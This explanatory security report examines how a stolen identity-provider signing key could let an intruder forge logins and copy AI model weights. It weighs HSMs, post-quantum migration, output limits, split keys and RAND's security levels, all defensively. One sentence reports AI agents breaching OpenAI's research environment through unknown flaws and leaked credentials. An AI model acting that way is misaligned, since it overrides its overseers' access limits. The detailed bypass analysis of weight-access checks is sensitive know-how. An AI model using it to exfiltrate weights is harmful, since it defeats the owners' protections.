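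A large bank or government department may be able to negotiate such terms, while a company with 50 employees usually has to accept the standard contract. Even the bank's contract mainly provides compensation or a way to leave after something has gone wrong.

Logs are more useful during an attack. Galluzzo and Regenscheid observe that in many real cases, studying account activity and the provider's logs was the only way to detect misused tokens. The draft requires providers to make "information about their log data" on tokens available to federal customers. That wording could mean the log entries or only a description of them, so a contract should require the entries.

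The most valuable log entry for Ana's employer would be the identifier of each token the provider issued, because the employer could look for forgeries by comparing those identifiers with the ones payroll accepted. The final guide forbids logging whole tokens or the personal data in them, but the comparison needs only an identifier that reveals nothing about the user. Payroll should also raise an alarm if it receives two tokens with the same identifier but different contents, since a forger can copy a genuine identifier.

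### What an audit cannot prove about a key's past

An auditor who finds a provider's signing key in an HSM can't tell by looking at it whether the key was generated there. The provider may have generated it on an engineer's laptop and imported it later, and the laptop might still hold a copy.

Some HSMs can give stronger evidence, called an attestation, which is a statement signed by the device that it generated a particular key and does not allow anyone to export it. If the attestation includes the verification key, a customer can check that that key matches the one in the provider's key set. The customer still has to trust the HSM's manufacturer, and the attestation doesn't show whether an intruder used the HSM to sign false tokens.

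A large provider may also be unable to promise that a key never left one device. The draft allows operators to copy keys between machines to share the workload, continue after a failure and keep backups. An auditor can check the operator's records of deliberate copies, but a crash dump or an intruder may create an unrecorded one.

Even the provider may not know a key's history. Microsoft could not establish how Storm-0558 obtained its key, partly because it had not kept the logs from 2021, so it could not have told customers even if a contract had required it to. A contract can at least require the provider to keep such logs from the day it creates a key until well after destroying it.

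Replacing the key is often more useful than investigating its history. If the provider creates a new key inside an HSM and withdraws the old one, unknown copies of the old key soon become useless. This doesn't help if an intruder still has access to the signing system, and it can't undo past logins.

### Who can change the signature algorithm

Customers of a hosted identity provider also depend on it to choose the signature algorithm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which specify newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

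The statement does not name any algorithm, so it gives no reason to believe that anyone can forge signatures made with RS256, the algorithm used for Ana's token, or with any other token algorithm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) interprets the statement as a strong sign that a sudden collapse of cryptography is not imminent.

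Even so, both companies are bringing forward the move of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company that wants to follow them can change the systems it runs, but to change the signature on Ana's token, several things have to happen in order:

1. The provider adds a post-quantum algorithm to its signing systems and creates new keys.
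2. It publishes the new verification keys.
3. Payroll's developer updates the application so that it can check the new signatures.
4. The provider starts signing payroll's tokens with a new key.
5. Payroll stops accepting the old algorithm.

The employer controls steps 3 and 5 at most. If it takes step 5 before the provider takes step 4, payroll will reject every genuine token and nobody will be able to log in.

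Step 5 is essential. Anyone who could calculate an RSA private key from the public verification key could sign a token with RS256, and payroll would accept the token unless it had stopped accepting that algorithm. New signatures on Ana's genuine tokens would not prevent this. An HSM would not help either, because the attacker would not need to steal the key. Replacing keys often would help only if the calculation took longer than each key stayed in use.

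Providers have reasons to move slowly. Their HSMs and software have to support the new algorithm, and they can't retire the old one until the applications that depend on it have switched. Google publishes one key set for every application that accepts Google accounts, so it would probably have to support both algorithms for some time.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The final NIST guide warns that tokens may become too big for cookies and web request headers, according to sheryl's (2026) study notes in Chinese, *NIST IR 8587 權杖與身分聲明防護指引*. A 2048-bit RSA signature takes up 342 characters in a token, while one made with ML-DSA-65, a version of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes up 4,412. Browsers commonly allow only about 4,096 bytes for a whole cookie. An employer can prepare by listing the algorithms its applications use and testing the applications with oversized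 tokens.

Microsoft aims to move its critical products to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. If Entra ID's token signatures changed only at the start of that year, a customer that finished moving its own systems in June 2027 would depend on the old signatures for another 18 months. Customers should ask Microsoft for a date specific to token signing, which they can compare with the US government's timetable for retiring algorithms that quantum computers could break. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers that timetable.

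A company that runs Keycloak can add a signing algorithm itself because the code is open, while one that runs AD FS has to wait for Microsoft to update the software. If either company uses its server to log in to Microsoft 365, Entra ID must also accept the new signature. Entra ID then issues its own token for the mail system, and only Microsoft can change the signature on that token.

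## When a provider's keys guard AI model weights

An AI company that logs its engineers in through a hosted identity provider depends on that provider's signing key like any other customer, but the theft of that key may do it more harm. Its most valuable files are often its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. According to the US research organization RAND (2024), a thief who copies the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture to run the model, and the weights may reveal the architecture. Replacing the stolen signing key would not recover the copied weights.

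### What AI companies have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a research environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud that used Entra ID for identity. Engineers needed approval from more than one person to read storage that contained model weights. An in-house service called AccessManager handled the requests, and the permission expired unless someone renewed it. GPT-4 suggested which role an engineer should ask for, but people made the decision. Storage was connected through private network links, and programs in the environment could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list.

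That account dates from June 2024, and OpenAI's arrangements may have changed since. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes an in-house team that builds the systems protecting model weights "across multiple cloud environments". IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's staff use hardware security keys. These protect against phishing, but not against someone who can sign tokens, because that person never has to log in.

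Anthropic published its measures for protecting model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), two people must authorize access to the weights, the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, and staff computers can run only approved software. These are among more than 100 controls that Anthropic said were aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors". The best-known users of stolen signing keys, in the SolarWinds attacks and the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, had government backing. Some of Anthropic's controls would also hinder such intruders, though that was not their main purpose.

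*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter measures against the most capable states. It thanks security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing, but notes that this does not imply endorsement. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights. A thief could take such a copy without a token for the company's storage.

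### From a login to a weight file

Suppose Mei, an engineer at an invented AI company, needs to load a weight file onto a test machine. The company rents its identity service and its storage from the same provider, and has added controls like those that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. Her request goes through these steps:

1. Mei's laptop joins the company's private network with a certificate that the company issued.
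2. Mei logs in with a hardware security key. The provider signs a token for the company's access service.
3. The access service checks the token and records her request to read the file for four hours.
4. Her colleague Tomas logs in the same way and approves the request.
5. The access service adds Mei to the list of accounts that may read the file.
6. The provider signs another token, this time for the storage service. Storage checks the token, the list and whether the request came over the private network.
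7. The test machine asks a key service to decrypt the file, then loads it.
8. Mei runs her test and sends the results to her laptop. A device at the edge of the protected network limits how much data can leave.

The table shows which of these checks would stop someone who had stolen the provider's signing key.

| Check | Would it stop the forger? |
|---|---|
| Approved laptop | Yes, if the network checks the company's certificate; no, if the provider checks the laptop during login |
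| Mei's login | No |
| Second approver | No, if Tomas approves with the provider's token; yes, if he signs with a key that the access service already has on record |
| Permission to read the file | No, because the forger can impersonate an account that has it |
| Network path | Yes, unless a forged administrator's token is enough to change the network settings |
| Decryption key | No, if the key service relies on the provider's tokens; yes, if it requires proof that the provider can't make |
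| Limit on outgoing data | Yes, if hardware enforces it; perhaps not, if an administrator can raise it after logging in through the provider |

Approval by two people is a good defence against a dishonest engineer or a stolen laptop. But in Mei's company both approvals rely on the same signing key, so anyone with that key can forge one token as Mei and another as Tomas.

The forger may be able to avoid the approval altogether. Training and testing programs read weights at all hours, so the company gives their service accounts standing permission instead of requiring two people to approve access whenever a machine restarts. A forger who signs a storage token in the name of one of these accounts skips steps 2 to 5 and faces only the network path, the decryption key and the limit on outgoing data.

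Those three checks are only as strong as the login that protects their settings. The company should therefore require a second signature, from a key the provider doesn't have, both to change these settings and to access the file.

Intruders can also get in without a signing key. AI agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure through weaknesses that included previously unknown flaws and credentials leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

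### How long it would take to copy the weights

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes. RAND's example of a limit for a research server is 400 kilobytes an hour, and at that rate the same copy would take about 285 years.

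The thief may not need the whole file, because a model often works well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and part of a model may be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size. That reduces 285 years to about 29, which is still long enough.

For companies facing state attackers, RAND suggests that hardware limit all output to, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year. If the limit were based on the full terabyte, it would allow 50 gigabytes a year, and a thief could take a 100-gigabyte version in two years. If it were based on the smaller version's size, the theft would take 20 years.

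Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. How well such limits work depends largely on how much data the model has to send out. Suppose a public service sends a million replies an hour, averaging 2 kilobytes each. That is 48 gigabytes a day, so a thief who could disguise weights as replies could take a terabyte in three weeks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their own limit assumes the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and that a company needs other controls when they aren't. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area.

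A device at the edge of Mei's network can't enforce the limit on every transfer, because cloud storage services can often copy a file directly from one customer's account to another's without sending it through either customer's network. The company has to block such transfers in the storage service too.

A limit on outgoing data does little to protect secrets that fit in a few pages. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. Engineers write about these methods in email, documents and code. If the provider's tokens control access to these, someone with the signing key could read them much as the intruders read the State Department's email in 2023. The provider's key may therefore put a company's methods at greater risk than its weights.

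### Three ways to arrange identity and storage

The table compares three layouts before any of the extra checks in Mei's company are added. "Company's key" means the signing key of an identity server that the company runs itself.

| Layout | With a stolen provider's key | With a stolen company's key | What holding the signing key would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor provides identity and storage | Thief can log in as staff and read storage | The same, if the company's server is federated with the vendor; otherwise there is no such key | Protection for applications the company runs, but not for storage |
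| One vendor provides identity and another provides storage | Thief can read storage with either vendor's key | The same, if the company's server replaces the identity vendor or is federated with it | One fewer vendor whose key opens storage |
| The company runs both | Thief cannot read storage, but may be able to read hosted mail or code | Thief can log in as staff and read storage | Nothing, since the company already holds it |

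Using two vendors is riskier by default than using one, even though neither has everything, because the login is federated and a thief needs only one of the two vendors' signing keys.

The company can take advantage of using separate vendors by encrypting the stored weights and keeping the decryption key from both. Someone with either vendor's signing key could then download only an encrypted file. The storage vendor's machines would still have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so this protects the stored file better than the running model.

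If the company runs the whole identity system itself, attackers will want to steal its own signing key instead. It should keep that key in an HSM and apply the same extra checks it would want with a hosted provider. It also needs a large enough security team. RAND suggests at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, to resist organized criminals and insiders, and about 100 people to resist most state attackers. A large AI company can afford a team of either size, but a start-up with 60 employees can't.

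### When the provider also runs the machines

If the identity provider also runs the machines that hold the weights, taking the signing key away from it may not seem worthwhile. The provider controls the storage software, the computers and the building, so it doesn't need to forge Mei's login. It could read the weights directly or change the storage service to ignore tokens.

This is largely right about a provider that turns against its customer, or an intruder who controls the provider's whole platform, but wrong about a thief who has only the signing key. Storm-0558 could sign tokens for Exchange Online, but there is no public evidence that it controlled the mail servers. If those servers had required a further proof that the group couldn't produce, the stolen key would not have been enough.

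A signing key that only the customer could use would therefore add protection, provided that storage accepted only that key. Microsoft and Google document no such option for their storage services. An AI company can already control the decryption key and limit outgoing data. If it waited for a customer-only signing key instead, its weights would stay exposed. Both measures work against the same thief, and limiting outgoing data also works against dishonest staff with genuine tokens.

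Confidential computing could keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that runs the model. In RAND's version, a protected area of the chip generates the decryption key, never releases it and runs only audited and signed code. The provider could then own the machine without being able to read the weights.

Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can't isolate memory on their own and depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor. They also note that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks. A cloud provider physically holds the machines, so for now the customer has to trust it not to tamper with them.

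An AI company that rents both services from one provider should therefore start by taking control of the decryption key, the network path and the limit on outgoing data. Controlling the signing key would be worthwhile after that, mainly for the access service and other applications whose token checks the company can change.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, grouped attackers into five categories, and matched each category to a security level (SL). The levels are cumulative. RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a standard, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones.

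| Level | Attackers | Measures on identity and suppliers | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Current standard identity provider, single sign-on and a second factor | None required |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hardware security keys for sensitive access; security review of new suppliers | None required |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people; suppliers with access must be as secure as the company | 2 |
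| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Physically separate weight storage; hardware limits on all output | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network; very few trusted suppliers; no way to recover a lost key | 8 |

At the first two security levels, RAND considers an unmodified standard identity system safer than anything an AI company might build. From SL3 upwards, it says that "more proprietary investment is warranted, built on well-established infrastructure". A company could follow this advice by keeping its outside identity provider and adding its own checks for access to weights.

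Other parts of RAND's advice are harder to reconcile with using a provider that can sign login tokens for all its customers. RAND warns that an attacker may undermine a system with a stolen secret "even if that secret does not belong to the victim". One of its examples is the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates to confirm websites' identities. The attackers used false certificates to get into the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians, most of whom had probably never heard of DigiNotar. RAND also lists the 2023 theft of Microsoft's key among attacks on a victim's suppliers.

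At SL3, RAND requires that "No third-party service has access to the weights." The same level allows weights in a cloud provider's data centre, so RAND presumably means services with permission to read them. An identity provider has no such permission, but it can sign a token for an account that has it. Under a strict reading, a company would meet this rule only if the provider's token were never enough by itself to give access to the weights.

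The requirement for independent layers gives a clearer test. Each layer must hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. The company can list its checks and cross out every one that an attacker could pass or reconfigure with a forged token. At least one complete layer must remain at SL3, and at least three at SL4. Mei's company might pass at SL3 if its output limit is in hardware, but it would struggle to find three separate layers for SL4.

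At SL4, the company would probably have to change its storage as well. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the necessary isolation, though a specially built service might. At a minimum, the company's machines would need a dedicated room.

### The 2026 draft for the highest level

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only the SL5 measures that take years to prepare. It assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

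The draft prohibits connections between the protected network and any outside network. Engineers inside the protected network could not log in through a provider on the internet, so the company would have to run an identity service within the network. At this level, the security of the weights would no longer depend on a hosted provider's signing key. If the company bought the identity software from a vendor, it would still have to trust that vendor's updates.

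Thiergart and colleagues leave the engineers' login system to existing security standards and later versions. Their section on identification covers only AI chips, which prove what they are with keys built into the hardware, "without host-mediated trust". An intruder who took over the host computer could not impersonate the chip or read its keys.

The draft requires two people for operations on weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It suggests enforcing this by splitting a secret between them. That would solve the problem in Mei's company. If Mei and Tomas each had half of the secret that unlocks the weights, someone who forged tokens in both their names would still have neither half.

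The draft also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues don't extend this rule to identity, but a company could, by requiring signatures from two unrelated systems before anyone can read the weights. They accept that other components may have too few suppliers, in which case the company should "apply compensating supply chain risk mitigations".

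### Providers that build competing models

Google sells identity and cloud services and makes the Gemini models. Microsoft sells Entra ID and Azure and trains some of its own models. If an AI company uses either provider's identity service, a competitor has the technical ability to sign in as that AI company's engineers.

Providers can answer that contracts, reputation and separation of duties restrain them. A provider caught stealing from one customer could lose many others, and its identity and cloud business is probably worth far more than a rival's model, which newer models may overtake within months. The provider may also have invested in the customer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Google has in Anthropic. In the known thefts of signing keys, from Microsoft and from AD FS servers, outsiders, not the providers, used the keys.

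Reputation matters less to a single employee who could sell the weights than to the provider. Separation of duties is meant to stop such an employee by ensuring that nobody can use the signing key alone. This is a good control, but customers usually have to trust the provider that it works. Contracts also leave customers dependent on the provider, because a customer has to detect a theft before it can sue, and much of the evidence would be in the provider's logs.

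A provider therefore seems much less likely to steal a customer's weights than to have its own keys stolen. It could more plausibly misuse what it sees without forging anything: when a customer's teams grow, which new applications they open and who works through the night before a release. A competitor might find this information useful, and requiring a second signature would not hide it. The customer needs a contract that forbids the provider's AI staff from using such data, and it can give sensitive projects uninformative names.

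A specialist such as Okta has less of a conflict of interest because it doesn't sell a competing frontier model, though it may rent machines from a cloud company that does. An AI company that changes identity provider for this reason should also check that the new provider protects its keys at least as well as the old one, because an outside thief is the greater danger.

Governments can override all three restraints. RAND notes that a state may get into a supplier's systems through legislation or a secret agreement. If the AI company keeps the decryption key, the provider can hand over only encrypted files. The government then has to get the key from the company or attack the machines while the model is running.

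### When the provider locks the company out

A provider can also stop signing login tokens because of an outage, a court order, or an account suspension over a disputed bill or a mistaken fraud alert. An intruder with an administrator's account could cause the same trouble by deleting the company's users.

The disruption would affect training runs as well as people. Suppose a job uses 10,000 chips rented at $3 an hour each. When its token expires and it can't get another, it can't save its progress to storage. If the job stops, the idle chips cost $30,000 an hour, and the company loses any progress since the last save.

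The three layouts differ in how the company can recover. If one vendor provides both services, emergency accounts that bypass the normal login help during a login outage, but not if the vendor suspends the whole contract, because the vendor also has the machines and the weights. With two vendors, the company can use emergency accounts at the storage vendor to work without the identity vendor for a time. If the company runs both services itself, an identity provider can't lock it out, though it can still lock itself out by mistake.

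Preparing for lockout can make theft easier. Emergency accounts bypass normal checks, and RAND is particularly concerned about such "break glass" access. The company should protect each account with hardware keys and require two people to use it, and every use should trigger an alarm. A spare copy of the weights at another vendor would let the company keep working after a suspension, but RAND lists less secure copies among the ways thieves get around a company's main defences.

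Using two signing systems involves a similar trade-off. Requiring both signatures locks Mei out whenever either system fails, while accepting either one makes lockouts rare but lets a thief in with only one key. The company can use different rules for different actions, requiring both signatures to read or copy weights but accepting either one to shut out an intruder or let a running job save its progress within the protected network.

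A company that controls the decryption key can also lose it, and at SL5 RAND allows no recovery system for keys that protect weights, so the weights would be gone for good. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which gives an idea of what replacing lost weights might cost.

Splitting the key reduces this risk without adding a separate recovery route. The company could divide it among five people so that any three can unlock the weights together. A thief would have to steal three shares, and the company could still unlock the weights after losing two. If each person had a 2% chance of losing their share in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three would be about 1 in 13,000. That estimate holds only if the shares are kept in different places, since a fire in a safe holding three of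 them would destroy the company's access.
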